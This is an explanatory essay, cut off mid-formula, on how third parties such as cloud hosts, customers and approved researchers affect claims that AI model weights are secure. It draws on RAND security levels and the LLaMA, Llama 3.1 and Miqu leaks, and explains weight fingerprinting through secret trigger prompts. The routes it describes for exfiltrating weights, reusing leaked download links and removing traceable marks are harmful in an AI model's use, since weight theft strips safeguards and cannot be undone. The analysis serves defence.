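# Cloud hosts, partners and early-access researchers in arguments that AI model weights are secure

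## How a claim that weights are secure comes to depend on other organisations

The weights of a large AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. Developers of the most capable models therefore tend to keep the weights private and sell access through a controlled interface, and some publish claims about which attackers their security will stop. Whether the weights are secure usually depends partly on the computers and staff of other organisations. Cloud companies run the model in their data centres, large customers may hold their own copy, and outside researchers sometimes get the model before the public does.

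Weights attract thieves because copying them costs far less than training them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

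The developer also cannot undo the loss. It can suspend a customer who misuses its interface, but it cannot control a copy on somebody else's machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the restrictions on what a model will do are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so whoever holds the weights could remove the restrictions and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. Once the files are circulating on the internet, nobody can recall them. RAND counted one certain case in which one of the best models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

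The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who received the files legitimately does not count as theft. The difference matters little to the developer, which loses control of the weights in both cases.

### Where the copies are

RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public interface, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently. The machines may belong to the developer or a cloud host in the first four environments, and they belong to a customer or partner in the fifth.

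Each environment tends to hold more than one copy of the weights. Training software saves intermediate versions, and a host that serves a popular model loads the weights onto many groups of machines, possibly in several countries. An outside evaluator who receives the files becomes another holder, but evaluation doesn't always require a copy. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes closed models as ones that people reach only through controlled interfaces, and an evaluator can do a good deal of work through these.

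Weights may also exist in unplanned copies. RAND lists leftover training versions, forgotten backups, and "temporary" copies that researchers never deleted. Lisa Thiergart said in the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* that developers' staff sometimes still keep weights on research hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. RAND cites an earlier example from outside AI, in which attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment.

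The size of model weights helps the defender. As the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, nobody can memorise a terabyte file or recite it over the telephone. A defender can also cap how much data may leave the machines. At the cap RAND uses as an example, 400 kilobytes an hour, one terabyte would take about 285 years to get out. RAND advises planning as though the file were at least ten times smaller, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief. At a tenth of the size, the transfer would still take about 28 years. But a cap protects only the network where it is installed, so even a strict cap on a developer's own data centre does not protect a copy that a partner keeps on an ordinary server.

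### The parts of a weight-security argument

Engineers in aviation, rail and similar fields have long had to justify the claim that a system is safe, which they do with a written argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes such a "safety case" as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety, in which some doubt typically remains. A security case has the same structure. In the terms of *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), the writer breaks a top claim into sub-claims, according to some strategy, until evidence can support each one directly. The writer also states the assumptions behind each step and the context that defines what the claim covers.

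An imaginary developer trains a model in its own data centre and serves customers from one cloud host. It might argue as follows that the weights are secure.

- Top claim: no organised criminal group will obtain the model's weights in the next twelve months.
- Scope: criminal groups but not intelligence services; every machine that stores or runs the weights.
- Sub-claim about the developer: criminals cannot take the copy in its data centre. Evidence: access logs, and the report of specialists whom it hired to break in.
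- Sub-claim about the host: criminals cannot take the copy in the cloud. Evidence: an auditor's report that the host supplied.
- Sub-claim about completeness: no other copies exist. Evidence: a search of the developer's storage and a record of every transfer.
- Assumption: the host has described its systems accurately and will not weaken them during the year.

The argument makes a separate sub-claim about each holder of the weights. A thief needs only one copy, so the overall claim that the weights are secure follows only if every sub-claim is true, and each added holder adds some chance of loss. The argument also needs a sub-claim that the list of holders is complete. This is easy to leave out and hard to prove, because searching the developer's own storage will not find a copy that a partner's engineer made.

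The sub-claim about the host is a delegated claim, meaning it is true only if a third party keeps its copy of the weights secure. The developer can hire attackers to test its own data centre at any time, but it needs permission to test a cloud company's. Much of what it knows about the host's security comes from the host itself.

Real arguments are longer but similar. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security around the model's weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company lists the attackers it means to stop, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, and those it leaves out, such as state attackers who target it specifically. It names six routes of attack, including attacks on cloud infrastructure providers. It describes more than 100 new controls to counter them, such as requiring a second person to approve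 any employee's access to the weights, and offers audits and certificates as evidence. It also says that it is not claiming "total assurance".

### RAND's attacks and security levels

An argument of this kind needs a way to say which attackers it covers, and the vocabulary most people in the field use comes from RAND. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get at weights or to advance towards them, in nine categories:

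- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND used the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A measure against an attack belongs, roughly, to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack.

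Several of the 38 attack vectors run through other organisations. One is "vendors with access to information", where an attacker breaks into a supplier on a completely separate network and takes the customer's data from there. Another is the theft of additional, less secure copies of the weights. An attack can also pass through more than one supplier. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a firm that manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's own vendors, and from there reached 366 companies. The scores for these vectors are among the least settled. RAND reports that the experts' opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on supply chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence, which matter most when another organisation owns the building where the weights are stored.

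What RAND asks for changes sharply as the levels rise.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks where other organisations are involved |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Copies mainly with standard cloud providers, whose guards supply the physical protection |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | A standard cloud provider's data centre satisfies the rule on guarding; the security team reviews all new vendors |
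| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other organisations; no third-party service with access to the weights; suppliers who could reach sensitive material as secure as the developer |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; no third-party access to the weights or the protected area; confidential computing when available |
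| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or purpose-built sealed devices; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |

At SL2, using a cloud host helps the developer, who can assume that the host's guards are in place. RAND suspects that at SL4 standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements, though "a more boutique service" might.

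At SL3, RAND permits storing weights with a cloud provider but forbids any third-party service from having access to them. These rules are consistent only if storing the weights on a host's machines does not give the host access, which depends on what the host's staff can actually do. RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of access at this level: at most 100 may run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. A developer can count its own employees against those caps, but it would have to ask the host how many of the host's employees have each kind of access.

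RAND wrote the measures for AI developers to carry out themselves and did not set a separate benchmark for hosts or partners. But it warns that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the other copies are protected. A developer at SL3 whose partner holds a copy at SL2 therefore has, for practical purposes, a model at SL2.

The institute's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and know-how behind models, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels. It also renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", without changing their content.

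In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible". In August 2026, however, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and could be built today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND's revised view therefore applies to running models under these restrictions, not to training them or to ordinary commercial clouds.

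The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group outside RAND, is turning the top level into a detailed standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make the level reachable by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, developers would pass security requirements to their suppliers, who would pass them to their own subcontractors.

### Six ways to hand over a sub-claim

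A developer that uses a cloud host or a partner needs something to stand in for evidence about that organisation in its argument that the weights are secure. It has about six options, and each depends on a fact that could turn out to be false.

The easiest option is for the developer to claim only that its own systems protect the weights against criminals. That claim can be true even when a partner's copy has leaked onto the internet. But it doesn't hold for the model as a whole once a single copy is kept outside those systems, and readers can't tell this unless they know which systems the claim covers.

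Alternatively, the developer can include the host in the claim and assume it is secure. RAND does this at the lower security levels, and it is sensible for a small company, which will seldom guard a building or maintain a login system better than a large cloud provider does. A flaw in the host's own platform would defeat this assumption. RAND gives two examples of such flaws at Microsoft, neither of which customers could have fixed. ChaosDB made it possible to take over customers' accounts on the Azure cloud remotely. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders used a stolen cryptographic key to forge login tokens and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations.

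A developer can cite its host's security certificates as evidence that the weights are secure. The usual ones are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Anthropic cites both for its own systems. Both are evidence of an independent check, but they don't show that the weights are secure if the audit did not cover the machines that hold the weights, or if the standard has no test for the attack in question.

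The second possibility is a real one for AI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines where the assumptions behind SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several American government standards fail in AI data centres. It considers centres with a single owner and a single tenant, which are simpler to secure than those of a host that must also keep many customers apart. Official guidance is still being prepared. NIST, the American standards agency, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026 as an initial draft for comment.

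People are harder to certify than machines, and a developer may exclude the host's staff from its security claim. RAND's SL2 excludes insiders altogether, though RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anthropic covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones, defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. People disagree about whether this exclusion applies to a cloud host's technicians.

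This kind of exclusion is honest if the developer states it, and every security claim excludes somebody. But an attacker the claim covers can work through someone it excludes. Suppose the claim covers criminal gangs but not the host's staff, and a gang bribes one of the host's technicians to steal the weights. The claim was false if the developer attributes the theft to the gang, but it stands if the developer attributes the theft to the technician, even though the weights are stolen either way. The exclusion is therefore safe only if attackers within the claim's scope cannot recruit or impersonate the people outside it, and RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and credential theft.

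A more ambitious approach is to remove the need to trust the host. The main candidate is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and is meant to hide it even from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a joint paper on how to use it for running models, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. A physical attack on the hardware would defeat it. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not protect against such attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial makers still excluded these attacks from the threats they design against. That is a serious gap for this purpose, because the host is the one party certain to have physical access to the chips.

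Finally, the developer can use a contract to require the other organisation to protect the weights. Anthropic, for example, says that third-party partners must implement equivalent controls. A contract gives the partner a reason to comply and lets the developer sue if it doesn't, but it does not show that the partner has complied, and damages cannot undo a leak. The delegated claim fails if the partner never put the controls in place, or if it passed the work to a subcontractor that the contract does not bind.

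Carmakers face the same weakness because they buy most of a vehicle's parts from suppliers. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) reports that carmakers have suppliers show in regular review sessions how they have implemented the security requirements, and that carmakers test a sample of those requirements. In some cases they also ask for the supplier's own safety case and check that its claims fit with theirs. A cloud company with a security department could answer such a request, but a university researcher who has downloaded the weights to a laboratory server usually could not. For recipients like that, the developer may have little to rely on besides the signed terms.

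## LLaMA, 2023: weights sent to approved researchers

Meta relied on little more than terms of this kind when it began sending the weights of LLaMA, its newest language model, to researchers who applied for them in February 2023. About a week later, anyone could download the same files from a public file-sharing network. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's systems. The weights apparently leaked through someone Meta had approved, or through someone who obtained an approved person's download link or files.

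### From the application form to the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in a post titled *Introducing LLaMA*. The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Meta hoped that models of this size would let researchers without much computing power study how language models work and fail. It offered a noncommercial research licence and said it would decide case by case whom to approve, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world could apply.

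Applicants filled in a Google form. According to Meta's instructions in *LLaMA*, the public repository for the model's code, approved applicants would get an email with a signed link to paste into a short script that downloaded the weights. A signed link contains a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. The server usually doesn't check who is using the link, so a person who forwards it also gives the recipient access.

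Someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on the Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, and gives the username as "llamanon". Somebody then submitted a pull request, a proposed change, to Meta's own repository that offered the torrent alongside the Google form. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", and the magazine took it as a dig at the application process.

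Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the model by torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he found the leaker's own download link from Meta in one of the files that had already arrived. The link still worked, and Presser announced on Twitter that he could download the weights directly from Meta's server at 220 megabytes a second. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Presser then put a complete copy online in 90 minutes, using a hosting company that charged nothing for outgoing data.

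In the notes to his download script, Presser gives the total size as 235 gigabytes and the download time as 98 minutes. Under RAND's example cap on outgoing data, the same files would have taken about 67 years to leave Meta's network, but a cap doesn't protect weights that the developer sends out on purpose.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still believed in its release strategy. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices. Meta refused to discuss the files' origin or authenticity with The Verge, but Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared them with the official release, told The Verge that they matched.

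Meta tried to remove copies. Vice reported an early takedown request, and the head of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, warned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub about Presser's script. GitHub applied the notice to the original repository and other users' copies of it, 403 in total. This removed a widely used set of directions to the weights but did not affect the torrent.

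On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's machines instead of sending them a copy. The senators acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix weaknesses, but they put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

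They wanted answers by 15 June, and no written reply from Meta seems to be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment, though he told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to open science. Later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta was working on a version for commercial use. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, free for research and commercial use.

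### What Meta checked, and whom it approved

Meta does not appear to have published the criteria it applied to LLaMA's applicants. The closest available comparison is its earlier release of OPT-175B, a larger model that it began sharing with researchers in May 2022. Meta (2022) said it prioritized people who linked to previous publications, wrote from a university or industry laboratory address, and described their research plans in detail. Staff screened each request by hand for consistency before sending a download link. By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested OPT-175B, and Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities.

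Checks like these help establish who is applying and whether the stated purpose makes sense. They don't cover where the applicant will store the files, who else can log in to that machine, or what happens to the copy when a student leaves.

Meta may have asked for less in LLaMA's case. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying the company had given access without much questioning. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gives the senators' view that the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Neither is strong evidence, because anyone can post on Reddit and the senators were asking Meta for facts they did not have.

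The number of recipients is also unknown. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA by July 2023, but it did not say how many it approved (Meta, 2023). If it approved roughly 15%, as it had for OPT-175B, it would have sent the weights to about 15,000 recipients. However, many of those requests probably came after the leak. Only the people Meta approved in the first week matter for the leak, and there could be far fewer of them.

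Meta probably knows whose link was in the torrent. Presser assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each person and could check its list for the matching one. Analytics India Magazine reported that the identifier was meant to catch leakers, and that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days. The leaker's name has never become public. Even a match would identify only the person to whom Meta sent the link, and that person might have shared it with a colleague or had it stolen.

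The clue was also easy to remove. The link was in a script that accompanied the weights, and Di Ferrante's comparison suggests that Meta sent everyone identical files, so a more careful leaker would have deleted the script and left Meta with little to trace. A mark in the copy itself, of the kind at issue in the Miqu leak of 2024, is harder to remove.

### The argument that Meta's release implied

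Meta never published a security argument for LLaMA, but approving people one by one to prevent misuse only makes sense if most of those it turned away would not get the weights some other way. The implied argument would go roughly as follows.

- Top claim: people whom Meta has not approved will not obtain the weights.
- Sub-claim about Meta: its servers send the weights only to approved applicants. Evidence: the signed links.
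- Sub-claim about vetting: Meta approves only people who intend to respect the licence. Evidence: the forms, and Meta's review of them.
- Sub-claim about recipients: every approved person keeps the link and the files from everyone else. Evidence: their agreement to the licence.

The delegated claim was that recipients would keep the weights secure, and it was false, since one recipient's files reached 4chan. As far as outsiders can tell, Meta had only a promise from each recipient. It mentioned no storage conditions in its announcement, and there is no public evidence that it inspected anybody's machines.

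It is less clear why the recipient's promise failed to prevent the leak. The leaker may have lied on the form, in which case better vetting might have helped. An honest applicant may have changed their mind after seeing how badly other people wanted the model, which no background check can reliably predict. Or an outsider may have stolen the files from a recipient who meant to keep them private, in which case the weak point was the security of a university or company computer. Meta's remark about circumventing the approval process could fit any of these explanations.

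The sub-claim about Meta's own servers was also false for a short time, because Presser downloaded the weights from Meta with somebody else's link. Meta could have prevented this on its own, for instance by making each link expire after one download, but it would have made little difference by then because the torrent was already spreading.

### The arithmetic of many recipients

Suppose a developer sends its weights to N recipients, each of whom leaks them with probability p over some period, and suppose that what one recipient does has no bearing on the others. Each keeps the weights safe with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is:

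1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1%, five recipients give a 0.5% chance of a leak and 1,000 recipients give 63%. To keep the total risk at 1% with 1,000 recipients, p must be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. When the total risk is small, it is roughly N times p, so with ten times as many recipients, p must be a tenth as large to keep the risk the same.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 668 recipients (as for OPT-175B) | 1,000 recipients | 15,000 recipients |
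|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 49% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 78% |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 14% |

It is hard to see how an application form could justify putting the chance that a recipient leaks the weights as low as one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that from experience, a developer would need to observe about 300,000 similar recipients without a single leak.

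The leak is weak evidence that LLaMA's recipients were careless. If 1,000 people had the weights and each was 99.99% reliable, there was still nearly a one in ten chance that somebody would leak them. OPT-175B went to 668 entities and apparently did not leak, since Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. But if each entity had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, there was about an even chance that none would, so the two groups of recipients may have been equally trustworthy.

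The temptation was probably greater with LLaMA, though. Presser pointed out that its largest version ran on a single A100, a high-end AI chip that hobbyists could rent for about $2 an hour, while models of that quality usually needed eight A100s. A recipient's p depends partly on how many other people want the files and could use them.

Real recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, and one bad choice can account for most of the risk. If 999 recipients each have a 0.001% chance of leaking, the total risk is about 1%. Adding one recipient with a 5% chance raises it to 5.9%. N should also count the people who can reach the files rather than the institutions that signed for them. If ten people at each of the 668 entities could copy OPT-175B, and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, a leak was almost certain.

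Assuming independence, on the other hand, can make the risk look too high. A developer might be 90% sure that its vetting works perfectly, and think that otherwise each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients is now about 10% instead of 63%, because leaks happen only in the case where vetting fails. This lower figure depends on the developer being right about the 90%.

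### Harm, benefit and the defence of Meta

People began predicting harm as soon as the weights were out. The Verge quoted Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, who expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. The senators noted that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son who needs money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

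The known harm in the following months was modest. The senators' examples included users who had LLaMA write Tinder profiles and conversations. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, built a chatbot on it that produced hate speech when users asked. But the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so perfect secrecy among the recipients would not have stopped him. Stella Biderman, then director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, worried more about trust. She told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a good-faith release would make it harder for companies to share models with researchers.

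The benefits were easier to see. Within days people were running the largest version on one rented chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running such models on ordinary computers, which became the basis of many later tools. It is unclear how much of this was due to the leak, because approved researchers could have done much of it with their own copies. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and held back its weights while they talked to Meta.

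Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that he did not consider releasing LLaMA an unacceptable risk. The largest models at the time were far bigger, and an institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model with 40 billion parameters. He thought language models would have spread in much the same way without LLaMA.

Meta's defenders can go further and argue that the case was never a test of security, because the company wanted many people to have LLaMA. It took applications worldwide, defended its approach after the leak, and made the next version available to everyone. A developer that picks five evaluators, interviews them and inspects their servers is doing something quite different, so LLaMA is poor evidence of how often such recipients leak weights.

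This reply is fair about the value of p. Meta's copyright notices show that it cared about its licence, not that it designed the release to keep the weights secret. But the choice of recipients doesn't affect what happens once a copy is out. Meta cut off the leaked link within two hours, and Presser had a replacement running by the end of the night. He could have done the same with a copy from one of five hand-picked evaluators.

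### Llama 3.1, about a day early

Another Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, seems to have leaked shortly before its official release on 23 July 2024. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) described a torrent of about 764 gigabytes and a since-deleted Hugging Face repository. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gave the size as almost 820 gigabytes. The two figures agree if the smaller one is in binary units. Both are about right for the whole model, since 405 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes.

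The route is less certain, and the sources are newsletters and reposted articles. GenAI360 called it an accidental exposure on Hugging Face and said the files were then available through 4chan. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, suggested that the repository's owner had failed to make it private in time. None of the sources names the owner, who could have worked for Meta or for a partner with early access. Wallstreetcn also relayed a claim that the model's benchmark scores, released at about the same time, had come from a GitHub page belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud. That would be a leak of test results by a partner and would not show where the weights came from.

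If the story of the repository is right, a wrong privacy setting exposed the weights without anyone deciding to leak them, and vetting people's intentions would not have caught it. Meta was going to give the same weights away on the 23rd, so they got out about a day early.

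## Miqu, 2024: a customer's employee and a marked copy

Around 28 January 2024, six months before the Llama 3.1 leak, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b without saying who had made it. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's and that an employee of a business customer had leaked it. He also said that the copy was watermarked, meaning Mistral had hidden a mark in it.

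### How users guessed the origin

On the day of the upload, an anonymous user, possibly the uploader, posted a link to the files on 4chan, VentureBeat reported. The model's description page, *miqu 70b*, called it the "first model in the potential series" and gave few other details, but it told users to write their prompts in Mistral's format. Developers train each family of models on a particular prompt format, so this was evidence that the model came from Mistral. It was weak evidence, because anyone who builds on Mistral's public models may keep the format.

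The name "miqu" was another clue, and Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at the bank JP Morgan, wondered whether it stood for "Mistral quantized". The model also performed well. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) quotes a user who ran one of the files on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and got a score of 83.5. That put the model behind only GPT-4 and ahead of Mistral Medium, Mistral's strongest model at the time. This was one person's run of one benchmark, but the result helps explain why so many people wanted the files.

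Some users suspected a publicity stunt, since Mistral had released an earlier model by posting a torrent. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer. On 31 January, Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first public model.

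Whatever checks Mistral made on the customer, one member of the customer's staff was enough to defeat them.

### Quantisation

The leaked files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight with fewer bits than usual. Developers commonly distribute weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. A quantising program divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values.

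Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 values, enough to cover this range in steps of 0.1, so the program rounds a weight of 0.2317 to 0.2. It then saves a number from 0 to 15 for each weight, along with the block's starting point and step size, so that a computer can convert the numbers back to the rounded weights.

The rounding permanently loses detail, but language models still work after a surprising amount of it. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) quantised the attention weights, which relate the words of a text to each other, in five models. Rounding to four bits with a common method called GPTQ raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by only 1% to 3%. Rounding to two bits made the models useless.

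Miqu Dev's repository, *miqu-1-70b*, offered the model in three sizes. The table compares them with a 16-bit version on an ordinary 100-megabit connection and under RAND's example cap on outgoing data.

| Version | Size | Average bits per parameter | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time under RAND's example cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 140 GB | 16 | 3 hours | 40 years |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.6 | 65 minutes | 14 years |
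| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.7 | 55 minutes | 12 years |
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 2.9 | 34 minutes | 7 years |

The averages are higher than the names suggest because the format keeps some weights at higher precision and also stores the step sizes. Any of the three files fits on a 64-gigabyte memory stick. The smallest is about 5.5 times smaller than the 16-bit version, so RAND's advice to plan for a file ten times smaller leaves some margin. Smaller files also need less memory to run, so more people can use a stolen copy.

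### Mistral's response

Mensch proposed a change to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution", rather than asking for the files to be taken down, and Miqu Dev accepted it. The page grew from 491 bytes to about 8.5 kilobytes, and the new version has the words "Leaked from" above a large drawing made of block characters, apparently the M of Mistral's logo. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* said there was no sign that the company planned to have the model removed. About a year later, miqudev's repository still listed all three files.

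In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user did call for the model's removal, but others replied that they already had the files and offered to upload them again or share them by torrent. People had also begun to build on the model. One user converted it back to 16 bits, which makes further training easier but does not restore the lost detail. Another trained that version further and published the result as *Senku 70B Full GGUF*. A third, wolfram, made a larger model, *miqu-1-103b*, by interleaving copies of Miqu's layers.

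Mistral does not seem to have named the customer or the employee. No lawsuit, dismissal or cancelled contract has become public, although any of these could have happened privately. The mild response makes sense for a model that Mistral considered old. A joke would seem less likely if the leaked model were the company's newest, or one that its developer considered dangerous.

### How a developer marks each copy

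Researchers call a hidden mark in the weights a watermark or a fingerprint, and they haven't settled on a distinction between the two terms. If every copy has the same fingerprint, the developer can show that a leaked model is its own. To find out whose copy leaked, the developer needs a different fingerprint in each copy and a private list of who received which. Mistral has apparently never explained how its mark worked or whether it varied between customers.

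A common way to mark a model is to train it to respond to certain prompts in an unusual way. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of a key and a response. The key looks like an ordinary prompt, and the response is a sensible but unlikely continuation. One key describes proteins as the building blocks of life and ends with "they play a vital role". A typical model might continue with "in the functioning of our bodies", but the fingerprinted model continues with "as enzymes".

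The researchers rank the possible next tokens by the model's own probabilities to choose a response. They skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. They then train the model briefly on the pairs of keys and responses. The developer can check for the fingerprint by entering the keys and counting the correct responses, even when somebody else runs the model behind an interface. The team put 24,576 pairs into an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 without much harm to its performance.

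Training a separate copy for every recipient is slow, though. Liu and colleagues avoid this for "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each recipient gets a 16-symbol code made from four possible symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small sets of changes to the weights, one for each symbol at each position. To make a recipient's copy, the developer adds the 16 sets that match the recipient's code. This took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer for the two models the researchers timed.

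These changes have little effect until a prompt begins with a secret trigger. The router then picks an expert that stands for one symbol of the code. Each position in the code has its own trigger. A developer with the leaked files can watch which experts the router picks. It can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones to find which of the 64 sets explain the difference. If it can only reach the model through an interface, it compares the model's output with that of candidate copies.

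Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with up to 10,000 recipients, and matched every unaltered copy to its recipient. They recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests using only the text a model produced. The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on school mathematics fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, which a paying customer might notice. The method would not have worked on Miqu, which is based on Llama 2 and so has no experts.

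### The chance of a false match

An unmarked model may give some of the secret responses by luck. In Nasery and colleagues' method, the developer picks each response at random from k candidates, so a model that never learned the pairs will match at most one in k of them on average. If the developer tests M pairs and requires at least m matches, where m is more than M/k, the chance of a false match satisfies:

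chance of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

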